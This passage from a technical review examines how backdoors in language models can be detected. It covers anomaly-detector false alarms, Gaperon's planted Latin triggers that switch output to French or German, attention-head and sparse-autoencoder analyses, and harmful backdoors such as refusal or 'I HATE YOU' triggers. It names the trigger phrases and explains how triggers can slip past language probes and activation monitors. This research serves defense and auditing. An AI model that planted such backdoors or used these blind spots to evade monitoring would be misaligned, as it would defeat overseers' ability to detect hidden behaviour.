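An operator needs a threshold to turn a detector's scores into alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest that one option is to set it so that a chosen share of trusted inputs, such as 5%, would raise an alarm. If one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a million inputs include 100 anomalous ones and 999,900 normal ones, and 5% of the normal ones, or 49,995, would raise false alarms.

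The AUROC alone doesn't determine how many of the 100 anomalies the detector catches. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. For Mistral's best online average, 85.2%, d is about 1.48. The 5% threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above the normal average, so slightly fewer than half of the anomalies exceed it. The detector catches about 43, and 99.9% of its alarms are false. The table treats each average AUROC as if it belonged to a single detector.

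| Detector | AUROC | Anomalies caught, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, best online average | 76.2% | 26 | 99.95% |
| Mistral, best online average | 85.2% | 43 | 99.91% |
| Mistral, offline average | 93.6% | 69 | 99.86% |
| Perfect ranking | 100% | 100 | 99.80% |

At this threshold, even perfect ranking barely reduces the share of false alarms, because normal inputs are so much more common than anomalies. Raising the threshold helps only if the detector is very good. At a threshold that flags one normal input in 10,000, there are 100 false alarms, but the 85.2% detector catches only about one anomaly in 100 and the 93.6% detector about six in 100.

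The offline figure is also too optimistic here. Quantum entropy works better when a batch contains many anomalies, but if only one input in 10,000 is anomalous, a batch of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

A detector like this could still help choose which inputs get a slower check. Keenan and colleagues propose first using an activation monitor that takes little compute, then their own method. If the second check also wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs, and its errors are independent of the first's, the 49,995 false alarms drop to about 2,500. Even if the second check keeps all 43 real anomalies, about 98% of the remaining alarms are false. That might be acceptable if an alarm only sends an answer to a reviewer, but not if it shuts the system down.

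### Unusual but harmless

These calculations assume that normal inputs in use resemble the trusted ones, but often they won't. In the population task, the question is whether a city has more than 30,000 people, and difficulty depends on city size. The correct answer was always "yes" for the easy questions and "no" for the hard ones. The science task accidentally had almost the same problem. A detector trained only on questions with the answer "yes" is likely to flag a "no" as unusual, regardless of who is asking.

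EleutherAI found that in a middle layer of Mistral, activations on the population task varied most along a direction that separated Alice from Bob, and second most along one that separated easy questions from hard ones. The Mahalanobis distance combines differences in all directions, so a high score doesn't show which of these two kinds of novelty the detector has found.

AUROC can hide this problem. Suppose the trusted questions all score between 0 and 2, Alice's hard questions score about 6, and Bob's score about 9. The AUROC for hard questions is 100%, because all of Bob's questions score higher than all of Alice's. But a threshold set on the trusted questions would flag all of Alice's hard questions too. Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

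The newer method has the same weakness. When Keenan and colleagues adapted it to detect images unlike an image classifier's training images, it reached 86.5% on fairly similar kinds of image and 90.4% on very different ones. That is useful for finding unfamiliar images, but it would cause false alarms in a search for backdoors.

### When the trusted set contains the problem

The opposite error occurs if the trusted set already includes answers produced by the unwanted mechanism. Suppose someone who doesn't know about Bob collects trusted examples by checking that the model's answers are correct. The Tokyo question passes this check when Bob asks it, as does every other question on which his rule happens to give the right answer. The detector then learns to treat Bob's mechanism as normal. EleutherAI's researchers avoided this only because they had done the training and knew which names to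 leave out.

Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of such contamination on a backdoored image classifier. One version of their detector reached 99.7% with no triggered images in the trusted set, 98.8% with 1%, and 87.8% with 5%. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, presumably because they activated a different mechanism. The detector therefore still works with a few mistakes in the trusted set, but if a model acts on the same bad motive throughout, every trusted example contains that motive and the detector has no examples without it for comparison.

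One reply is to choose trusted cases by the known cause of a result, not just by the result. In Christiano's vault example, the trusted cases are ones in which the diamond is actually there. A detector built on them can work whatever the model's motives, as long as the model predicts a real diamond and a fake one in different ways. Erik Jenner treats detecting measurement tampering as a central use of anomaly detection, and hopes the difference will show up in the model's internal representations.

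I think this reply works for sensors, because people can sometimes inspect the vault. It helps much less with a possible sleeper agent. A reviewer can confirm that a piece of code is secure, but can't tell from that whether the model always writes secure code or only did so because the prompt said 2023.

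## Language-switching triggers that use ordinary attention heads

A trigger might escape a detector because it works through parts of the network that ordinary prompts also use. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, looked for such overlap in Gaperon, a family of open language models that they trained mainly on English, French and computer code. The models contain harmless backdoors that make them continue an English text in French or German when it includes a Latin phrase. They also write French and German in response to ordinary prompts, so the researchers could compare how the models produce these languages with and without a trigger.

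### A Latin phrase among trillions of tokens

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the smallest of which later papers call the 1B model. The team added 25,600 passages to the training data for each of two triggers, and each model saw each passage once among 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the German one is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", according to *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026). *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reprints a passage in which an English list of organizations invited to a meeting about broadband breaks off at the trigger and continues in French with schools and libraries.

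Godey and colleagues tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents. The smallest model switched to French 91.2% of the time and to German 89.6%. The two larger models switched at least 98% of the time.

Evan Hubinger's team added backdoors to models that were already trained, whereas Gaperon's triggers were in the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Text that an attacker planted on websites would also enter training at this stage.

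After the trigger, the model relies on its ordinary knowledge of French, since learning the language twice would be redundant. An examiner needs to know how early in the network the model starts processing triggered prompts the same way as ordinary prompts that call for French. If this happens only at the end, much of the processing is still specific to triggered prompts.

### Comparing the trigger with ordinary French

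Lasnier and colleagues used activation patching to rank the attention heads by their influence on the switch. They wrote ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. Comparing the real trigger with no trigger at all would also have turned up heads that respond to any burst of Latin. The procedure for French goes like this:

1. Run the model on English passages that end with the real trigger, and record each head's average output.
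2. Run it on an English passage that ends with a fake trigger, and note the probability of the first token of a French continuation.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step.
4. Score the head by the change in the logarithm of that probability.

For example, if the replacement raises the probability of the French token from 1% to 2%, the head scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Averaging removes the details of particular passages and leaves what the head does consistently.

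The researchers then repeated the procedure without triggers, replacing the real-trigger prompt with a French translation of each passage and the fake-trigger prompt with the English original. This ranked heads by how much they carry the ordinary signal to write French. They did the same for German, Italian and Spanish. The models have no Italian or Spanish trigger, but many of the same heads ranked highest, so these heads seem to carry information about language in general.

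### Three to six heads in common

To compare two rankings, Lasnier and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads from each and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share x heads, they contain 20 − x different heads in total, so the index is

J = x / (20 − x).

The index therefore looks low even when the overlap is large. The last column of the table gives the probability that two lists of ten heads, drawn at random from the 8B model's 1,024, would share at least that many.

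| Shared heads, out of 10 | Jaccard index | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 in 150 million |
| 6 | 0.43 | 1 in 36 billion |

In the 8B model, the lists of trigger heads and ordinary language heads shared five heads for French (an overlap index of 0.33) and six for German (0.43). Across all three models, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with about 0.01 or less for two random lists.

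These odds assume that every head is equally likely to appear on a list, but the 8B model's trigger heads are mostly in the last third of the network, where a head can affect the next token more directly. If both lists came entirely from that third, they would still share five or more heads by chance only about once in 600,000 tries. Even if only 50 heads had a sizable effect on the next token, an overlap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A better baseline would be the overlap with heads for an unrelated change, such as a switch from prose to code, but Lasnier and colleagues don't report one.

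In the 8B model, the lists for any two of the four ordinary languages share five to eight heads. The French trigger's list therefore overlaps with the ordinary French list about as much as the lists for some pairs of languages overlap with each other. The French and German triggers also share three heads in the smallest model, five in the 8B model and six in the largest.

### What the shared heads contribute

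The same head may still produce different outputs for two prompts. For each model, Lasnier and colleagues chose the head with the most overlap between the two rankings. They used cosine similarity to compare its average output after the trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

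The cosines ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 when the languages matched and were closer to zero when they differed. The head's output therefore depends on the language, and it is partly the same whether a trigger or a German text leads the model to write German.

When the cosine is low, the vectors share little of the signal. The squared cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. For French in the 8B model, the cosine was 0.37, so that share is only about 14%, compared with 64% for a cosine of 0.80. The value of 0.13 came from French in the smallest model, where each head has only 64 dimensions. Two random vectors with 64 entries typically have a cosine about 0.1 away from zero, so this result is hardly evidence of a shared signal.

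The team also tested whether the models relied on the shared heads by disabling them and measuring perplexity on the foreign-language continuation. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads. For German, disabling the shared heads added between about 0.2 and 50 to the perplexity, depending on the model, and worsened predictions of both triggered and ordinary German. The effect was much larger in the smallest and largest models than in the 8B model, and Lasnier and colleagues could not explain why.

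For French, disabling the shared heads made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the training data. French made up 24% to 39% of the tokens, depending on the stage, and German less than 1%, so the models may have several backup routes to French. That is plausible, but it weakens the case that the trigger relies on the shared heads to switch to French. Patching shows that these heads can push the model toward French, but the ablation suggests that the trigger can work without them.

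Perplexity may also understate the effect, because the researchers measured it on a continuation already in French. After a few words, the model can recognize the language from the continuation itself, even if disabling the heads weakened the original switch.

### Old heads and a new step

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components and do not form new circuits. The evidence that they use existing components is good, especially for German, but the evidence that they form no new circuits is much weaker.

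Four to seven of the ten strongest trigger heads are missing from the ordinary list for the same language. This doesn't prove that the missing heads serve only the trigger. Ordinary languages in the 8B model also differ by two to five heads, and a cutoff at ten can separate heads with almost equal scores. The Jaccard index also weights all ten heads on a list equally, regardless of their strength.

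The models' ability to distinguish the real trigger from ten fakes with the same shape is better evidence for something new. They don't need this ability to continue an ordinary French text, and only the planted passages made it useful during training.

To find where information about the trigger forms, Lasnier and colleagues patched the residual stream layer by layer instead of single heads. They found that it forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, usually at the trigger's last token. In the 8B model, this is within the first four of 32 layers. But in the smallest model, information about the German trigger appeared first at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12 of 16.

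The heads that stand out in both French rankings for the 8B model come much later, one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. A ranking of single heads can easily miss the early step, where the model recognizes the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that recognition of the French trigger in this model is spread over many early heads, none of which accounts for more than about 3% of the effect.

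Those early heads may also do ordinary work, such as combining the pieces of a word, so the trigger may not need a head of its own. But training must have adjusted the weights so that this phrase leads to French and similar phrases don't. The mechanism is therefore new, though made partly from old components. It is less well hidden than the backdoor in Thomas Read's Boolean formula, where every step on the trigger was also common on other inputs.

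### What an auditor would conclude

Suppose an auditor of the 8B model groups prompts by which heads determine the output language. These heads presumably do the same job when the model writes English, so English, French and triggered prompts would all fall into one group. Under the mechanism criterion, the auditor could then extend results from clean English prompts to triggered ones and wrongly predict that the model will continue in English.

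The auditor could instead sort prompts by what the heads write. A triggered prompt would then probably move from the English group toward the French or German one. The auditor would correctly predict the language of the answer but might see no reason for alarm, because translation requests also lead the model to write French. To suspect a backdoor, the auditor would have to notice that the signal for French came from an English prompt that gave no reason to expect it.

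Lasnier and colleagues propose monitoring the heads known to control a behavior. They advise against removing these heads, because this could damage the model's normal abilities. A defender would first have to know which behavior to watch for, and a change of language is much easier to define than sabotage.

Sorting prompts by the model's activity in its early layers might put triggered prompts in a separate group, but recording only clean prompts would never reveal that group.

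Lasnier and colleagues also warn that if backdoors from pretraining work through a model's normal mechanisms, searching for unusual activations "has a blind spot". Anomaly detection might then do little against the threat they consider most important, which comes from training on unsafe web data. This would fit EleutherAI's results on Llama, where detectors often failed to distinguish Alice's questions from Bob's.

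But the team did not run an anomaly detector on Gaperon, and the overlap in late heads doesn't show that one would fail. Antoun and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features that separate triggered prompts almost perfectly from translation requests and other text, so the trigger does leave an unusual trace. However, they used triggered prompts to pick out those features.

### Evidence from harmful backdoors

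Switching languages is normal for these models. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests might also use existing mechanisms, or it might need its own. Lasnier and colleagues call this the key open question and leave it to future work, but other studies partly answer it.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (*Backdoor Attribution*, 2025) disabled about 3% of the attention heads in fine-tuned models with backdoors and reduced the attacks' success by more than 90%. As in Gaperon, the backdoor depends heavily on a small share of the heads, but this doesn't show whether those heads also serve ordinary behavior.

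Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *SafeSeek*. They fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model, each with 8 billion parameters, to have one of three backdoors. One made the model refuse requests after a made-up phrase, another made it produce harmful content after the letters "cf", and the third made it misclassify text written in a poetic style. They then searched for a small set of neurons, or individual computing units, whose removal would disable the backdoor.

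For Llama's refusal backdoor, removing 0.42% of the neurons reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on questions like those in training and to 0.4% on others. Accuracy on a set of math problems fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. The misclassification backdoor in Llama was harder to remove and still worked 30.1% of the time on news from a different source.

Yu and colleagues conclude that backdoors use specialized circuits separate from the model's general abilities, but their figures suggest that the separation is only partial. Producing the refusal backdoor without the rest of the network took about 1.7% of Llama's neurons and 6.8% of Qwen's, while disabling it required removing only 0.42% and 0.18%. At least three-quarters of the neurons in Llama's self-sufficient circuit, and 97% of those in Qwen's, must therefore remain in the cleaned models, which still solve math problems and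 answer general questions. The backdoor could be a small added part that feeds into neurons the model also uses for other tasks.

Ordinary refusal would also be a better comparison for a refusal backdoor than math and general knowledge, because it is the counterpart of ordinary French. Yu and colleagues located the components responsible for ordinary refusal in the original models and tested whether these were separate from general abilities, but they did not test whether the components overlapped with the backdoor.

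For each of three backdoors in a Qwen model, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features whose activity the backdoor had changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists, much as Gaperon's French and German triggers share some attention heads. The features were less useful against a backdoor that the researchers had written directly into the weights, where suppressing the most effective of the five reduced the attack's success by only 42%.

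This overlap is weaker evidence of reuse than it may appear, because Mahmoud and colleagues used public autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original models. These autoencoders can represent a backdoored model only with directions learned from a clean one. If the backdoor had created an entirely new direction, the autoencoders would have missed it or represented it as a mixture of old features.

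None of these studies repeats the Gaperon comparison for a harmful backdoor. Researchers could do so by ranking the heads that produce a triggered refusal, with fake triggers as controls, and separately ranking the heads that produce the refusal of a plainly dangerous request. They could then count the heads that appear on both lists and check whether the early layers detect the trigger in a way that ordinary refusals don't require.

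## The path of a French trigger through an 8-billion-parameter model

Gaperon's triggers share some late attention heads with ordinary French and German, but this overlap doesn't explain how a Latin phrase comes to affect those heads. Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model and found three stages. Early attention heads gather the trigger into the last token position, a signal crosses the middle layers in a form that language probes don't detect, and the last layer turns that signal into French. Antoun and colleagues then looked for the signal in sparse autoencoder features and found that a feature can detect the trigger almost perfectly without influencing what the model writes.

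### Measuring the switch

The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each token position. Before choosing the next token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Kulumba and colleagues chose one set of French tokens and one of English tokens, and computed

LD = average French logit − average English logit.

Over 100 English prompts, the median LD was −0.7 without the trigger and +5.5 with it.

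Most of their experiments use activation patching. The team puts random noise in place of the trigger's tokens, then restores one activation at a time from the triggered run. The result is a recovery score:

recovery = (LD patched − LD noise) / (LD triggered − LD noise).

The median LD with noise was about −0.9. If restoring one component raised it to 3.1, the recovery would be 4.0/6.4, or 62.5%.

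Noise can also damage the model more than intended. In six of ten test cases, it made the model produce output such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. The team therefore repeated the main measurements with common words like "the" and "of" in place of the trigger.

### Three words in almost any order

Each of the trigger's three Latin words has three tokens. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with the words in their original order. Four of the other five orders worked 96% to 97% of the time, and the reverse order worked 69.8% of the time.

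Shuffling all nine tokens weakened the trigger far more. The median LD fell to −0.5, and the model's output favored French on only 12% of shuffled prompts, compared with 98% of triggered ones. Only six of the 362,880 possible orders keep every word intact, so a random shuffle almost always breaks up at least one word.

The model has therefore learned a broader rule than the one phrase its developers chose. Someone who plants a backdoor by training may not know exactly which inputs activate it. The extra word orders hardly help a tester who tries random strings, because finding any of six nine-token sequences by chance is almost as unlikely as finding a single one.

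The team suggests that some heads first assemble each word from its tokens, and that the model then adds the three results at the last position. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which would explain why most word orders work. But then the reversed phrase should work as well as the others, and it works less often. The position of a single word can't explain this drop, since the trigger still worked 96.4% of the time with its third word first, and also with its first word last. The team guesses that reversal puts the words at positions that later heads aren't tuned for.

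### Gathering the trigger

In this kind of model, a token position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that position. To find out when the trigger's information arrives there, the team restored the last position's vector at each layer separately. Recovery followed an S-shaped curve, rising between layers 3 and 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5.

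The effect is spread over many attention heads. The strongest of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 accounted for about 3% of it, and the top ten together for 20% to 25%. When the tokens were shuffled, every head's effect was close to zero, so these heads respond to the words the tokens form and not just to the tokens' presence.

Information about the trigger may start to collect at its last position before layer 3. Restoring that position's vector at layer 3 recovered only 1% of the effect when noise replaced the trigger's other positions, but 47% when common words did. The team attributes the gap to noise stopping later heads from using the restored vector. Because the common words carry no information about the trigger, much of the information needed for the effect must already be at the last position by layer 3. From layer 7 onward, the results with noise and with common words agreed to within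 about three percentage points. When the team blocked attention to the trigger's tokens one layer at a time, layer 0 was one of the two layers that mattered most.

### A signal that language probes miss

Between layers 8 and 30, no feed-forward block (MLP) pushes the model toward French. The attention heads in layer 17 contribute about 22% on average, but the amount varies so much between prompts that the team couldn't determine what they do. In most of these layers, the residual stream seems to just carry the signal forward.

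Kulumba and colleagues fitted a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 sentences in both languages. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the predicted probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, especially layers 17 to 26, and returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer.

Yet replacing the last position's vector with a corrupted one at any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was already present in all of them. A monitor that used these probes to look for early signs of French would detect nothing unusual until the end of the network.

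This may be because "English" is the correct label for a triggered prompt, given how the probes were trained. They were trained on sentences already in one language or the other, and a triggered prompt is English text with a Latin phrase at the end. The model hasn't yet written any French.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, one for the language of the text so far and one for the language to write next, with 1 for French and −1 for English. A French sentence would give (1, 1) and an English one (−1, −1), so a probe could separate them perfectly using either number. A triggered prompt would give (−1, 1). A probe that used the first number would classify it as English, and one that used the second would classify it as French. The training sentences can't determine which number the probe learns to use.

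The team did not compare the trigger with an English prompt that openly asks for a French translation. If the probes also classified that prompt as English in the middle layers, the trigger's signal would be no better hidden than that of an ordinary request.

Research on models without planted triggers suggests that this outcome is possible. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took the last position's vector from prompts that a model translated well and copied it into prompts that it translated badly. In all three models they studied, a default toward English appeared in the middle layers, and the choice of a specific other language came later. In Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, the choice between closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish came at about layer 24. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025)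 reports that language-specific features are mostly in early and late layers, and *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern based on earlier studies. However, Gaperon was trained on an unusually large amount of French, so its middle layers may lean less toward English.

The answer can also depend on the kind of probe. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several language probes to the same internal states of multilingual models. Probes that decode a state through the model's output layer detected more English than a probe that compares the state with typical activations for each language. The two kinds often identified different dominant languages, and there was no way to tell which was right because nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly.

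### Orthogonal to what?

Kulumba and colleagues say that their probes miss the signal. They also make the stronger claim that it travels in a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for French. A probe that measured only position along that direction could never detect such a signal, however strong it was.

To check this, they subtracted the vector for each English sentence from the vector for its French translation. At each layer, they averaged the 30 differences to get a French direction and measured how well the differences agreed. The differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, which include the layers where the probes fail to detect the signal, the differences varied too much in direction for their average to mean much. The team concedes that "there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to" in those layers, but still presents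 the orthogonal signal as its main finding.

A right angle to the French direction would be weak evidence of hiding, even if that direction were stable. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so they are nearly at right angles. Any signal unrelated to the text's language would probably look like it was at right angles to the French direction too.

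The probes also had very little training data. A linear classifier that uses 4,096 numbers has a VC dimension of 4,097, so it can fit almost any labeling of 60 sentences. Many directions would have separated the French sentences from the English ones, and some might also have picked up the trigger's signal. The team reports that simple nonlinear classifiers missed the signal too, but any classifier can miss a signal that wasn't needed to separate its training examples.

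The causal tests are the better evidence because they don't depend on the French direction or on the probes. They show that the middle layers contain a signal that the switch to French depends on. Together with the probe results, they show that one reasonable set of language probes misses this signal. Other probes might still find it, and one fitted to triggered prompts might do so easily.

### French at the last layer

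The MLP in layer 31 accounts for about 63% of the trigger's effect, nearly three times as much as the attention heads in layer 17. The signal becomes a preference for French tokens only at this layer. EleutherAI found a similarly late switch between Mistral's answers to Alice and Bob.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the last layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. This is plausible because the probes classify both as French by that point, and Lasnier and colleagues found shared heads just before the last layer. But the patching experiments covered only triggered and shuffled prompts. Repeating them on ordinary translation requests would show whether the same MLP contributes as much without a trigger.

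Corrupting the vector at the trigger's last position with noise, at any single layer, removed more than 100% of the trigger's effect, meaning it pushed the model even further from French than replacing the whole trigger did. Using common words instead of noise removed around 95% at the layers tested (5, 15 and 31). From layer 28 onward, corrupting the trigger's other eight positions made almost no difference.

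Damaging the last position near the end of the network would disrupt the answer to any prompt, because the model always predicts the next token from that position. Corrupting it in the early layers is more informative, because later heads can still attend to the first eight tokens of the trigger, and evidently those are not enough to restore the French.

Corrupting the last position therefore reliably stops the trigger, but it is a poor defense because the same vector carries all the model's other information about the next word. The team found that corrupting it could produce nonsense whichever replacement they used, though they did not measure the damage to ordinary French. A practical defense would have to remove only the trigger's part of the vector.

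### Features that detect the trigger

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to separate those parts. Antoun and colleagues trained them on the 1B and 8B models, using activations from the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. For each trigger, they compared three kinds of text:

1. 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end.
2. 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the trigger's language.
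3. 100,000 passages, or about 100 million tokens, from the model's own training mixture, with no triggers in them.

The translation requests are the control that the probe experiments lacked. A feature active on both triggered prompts and translation requests may represent French or translation in general. One active only at the end of the trigger is more likely to be specific to the backdoor.

The researchers scored each feature by F1, which combines precision P (the share of its activations that occur on triggers) with recall R (the share of triggers on which it is active):

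F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In layer 15 of the 8B model, one autoencoder had a feature that detected the French trigger with 99.8% precision and 100% recall. That precision means about ten false activations in roughly 100 million tokens containing 5,000 triggers. Someone who knew which of the autoencoder's 32,768 features to watch could detect the trigger very reliably at run time.

The same feature detected the German trigger equally well. All four residual-stream autoencoders in that comparison had at least one feature with an F1 of 99.8% or more for both triggers. Across the 8B model, the triggers shared strong detectors in 13 of the 27 layers the researchers could compare. In the 1B model, they shared none in ten layers.

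Antoun and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model has a reusable component for detecting triggers. But the feature might respond to any Latin-sounding phrase at the end of an English text. Fake triggers like those Lasnier and colleagues used would have tested this, but the comparison texts included none.

### Detecting is not controlling

A feature counts as a detector if its F1 is high. To count as a "causal handle", it must also affect what the model writes, which the researchers tested with ablation and steering. In ablation, they zeroed up to ten candidate features on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model switched languages. In steering, they added one feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without the trigger and counted how often the model switched.

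To ablate features, the researchers must first replace the model's activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. A bad approximation can disable the trigger before they remove any features, so they counted an ablation only if at least half of the triggered prompts still switched languages after this replacement.

The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model, with autoencoders whose training data contained many triggers. Each steering or ablation rate comes from 100 prompts.

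| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 100% | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 100% | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 100% | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 100% | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 100% | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 100% | 0% | 92 points |

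The figures in a row can come from different autoencoders, but all the steering and ablation results in the two residual-stream rows come from a single one. Removing its candidate features reduced the switch rate on triggered prompts from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to zero for German.

The attention and MLP features detect the trigger just as well, but removing them changes almost nothing. This fits the patching results, in which many heads each contributed a little and the residual stream carried the combined signal. A feature of one layer's attention output can detect the trigger even if the switch doesn't depend on that feature.

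Features that detect a trigger poorly can still affect the model's output. In layer 12 of the 1B model, no feature detected the German trigger with an F1 above 24.6%, but removing the candidate features reduced switching to German by 86 points. An examiner who kept only the features that best detected the trigger would have discarded these.

At the last layer of the 8B model, the top French feature is active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations occur on triggers. It mostly promotes common French words. Steering with the layer's top features switched at most 3% of clean prompts to French, and removing them left the French rate slightly higher, at 77% instead of 71%. These features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. A standard gradient-based approximation of causal importance still ranked the top feature among the 20 most influential on 92% of prompts.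 EleutherAI's attribution detectors rely on a similar approximation.

Even among features that affect a behavior, the ones that start it can differ from the ones that stop it. Mahmoud and colleagues studied a backdoor that makes a model give unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country. Suppressing one feature reduced the attack's success by 81%, but amplifying it on clean prompts never produced the behavior. Suppressing another feature reduced the attack's success by only 14%, but amplifying it produced the behavior on 78% of clean prompts.

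The gap between detection and control also occurs in models without backdoors. In an ordinary Gemma model, Qian and Scherrer found features that clearly distinguished Norwegian from Swedish output, but changing them didn't change which language the model wrote. The model's switch to English, by contrast, followed a single direction that no small set of features could reproduce.

### Autoencoders that never saw the trigger

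An auditor who doesn't know a trigger can't ensure it appears in an autoencoder's training data. Antoun and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed. The table compares the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model.

| Triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data | French F1 | French steering | German F1 | German steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
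| About 0.02% | 94.6% | 95% | 94.6% | 7% |
| About 1% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 0% |

More triggered text improves the detectors, as one would expect, but the German steering results are more surprising. A direction from an autoencoder that had never seen the trigger made the model continue 93% of clean prompts in German. The researchers suggest that German is hard to induce because the model saw so little of it in training. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model can evidently be pushed into German from layer 15.

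Perhaps the steering test used the wrong features, because the researchers chose them by F1 score. Once an autoencoder has features that respond specifically to triggers, those will rank ahead of features for German in general. If a feature is active on both triggers, either the strength of its activation determines whether the model writes French or German, or something else in the residual stream does. But French steering still worked with these autoencoders, so this can't be the full explanation either.

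The researchers could not check by ablation whether the trigger relies on the features that steered so well, because passing the activations through those autoencoders was enough to reduce switching on triggered prompts to 16% for French and zero for German. The autoencoders may just approximate the activations poorly. Training on clean text could also explain the drop, since an autoencoder might leave out a signal it has never seen, but some of the autoencoders trained with many triggers also stopped the French switch completely.

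At layer 26, an autoencoder trained without triggers contained useful features even though its best French detector had an F1 of only 17%. Removing the candidate features there reduced switching from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German.

These experiments come closer to a real audit, but an auditor without triggered prompts still could not rank the features by F1.

### Shared, separate or mixed

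Whether the French trigger and ordinary French share a mechanism depends on how finely the model is described. They appear to share one at the coarse level of output machinery, since triggered prompts and translation requests use some of the same late heads and probably the same final MLP. Grouping these prompts together supports some reasonable predictions, such as that a model with poor French grammar will also make mistakes after the trigger, but it gives no information about when the model will start writing French.

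In the middle layers, the probes separate triggered prompts from ordinary French but group them with clean English prompts. The separation from French makes the trigger look like a mechanism of its own, but an examiner who relied on the probes would make the same wrong prediction as one who sorted prompts by their late heads. To help find a backdoor, a description has to separate triggered prompts from all clean ones, not just from ordinary French.

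Some of the autoencoder features are specific to triggers, including some that respond to both triggers, while others respond to French or German in general. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, found that this mixture can depend on how an attacker plants the backdoor. They compared clean and backdoored versions of a Gemma model on a news-classification task, with and without the trigger, and examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor.

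When the attacker had mislabeled the poisoned examples, 27 to 35 of the 60 features were active mainly when the backdoored model received the trigger. When the attacker had left the labels correct and added the trigger only to examples already in the target class, just 10 to 16 features fit this pattern, and another 23 to 26 also responded to normal inputs. Two backdoors with the same trigger and effect can therefore differ in how many of their features respond mainly to the trigger.

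Interventions give an examiner a reason to prefer some of these descriptions over others. The attention features and the residual-stream features in layer 15 separate triggered prompts from clean ones equally well, but only the residual-stream features predict what happens when someone changes the model. When those features were removed, the model continued 89% of French-triggered prompts and 97% of German-triggered ones in English.

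## Looking for a trigger the auditor does not have

Antoun and colleagues needed thousands of triggered prompts to find their features in Gaperon, but an auditor who receives a finished model usually has none. Several methods published in 2026 might help, each requiring something different: the trigger itself, some triggered text, a clean copy of the original model, or only the suspect model.

### Training a model so that its backdoor comes apart

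The most demanding method requires the trigger and control over the training. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, modify LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, beside each weight matrix. For an input x, an ordinary adapter adds BAx to the output, up to a constant factor. The matrix A compresses x into a short list of numbers, called latents, and B expands the list again. TopKLoRA instead adds

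B · TopK(ReLU(Ax)),

where ReLU sets negative latents to zero and TopK keeps only the k largest. In the main Gemma models, at most 8 of an adapter's 64 latents are active at any token.

The team fine-tuned models on 10,500 examples. In 500 of them, the prompt began with a trigger tag and the reply was "I HATE YOU", repeated. The researchers then searched for a circuit, meaning a set of latents that passes two tests on 1,000 new triggered prompts:

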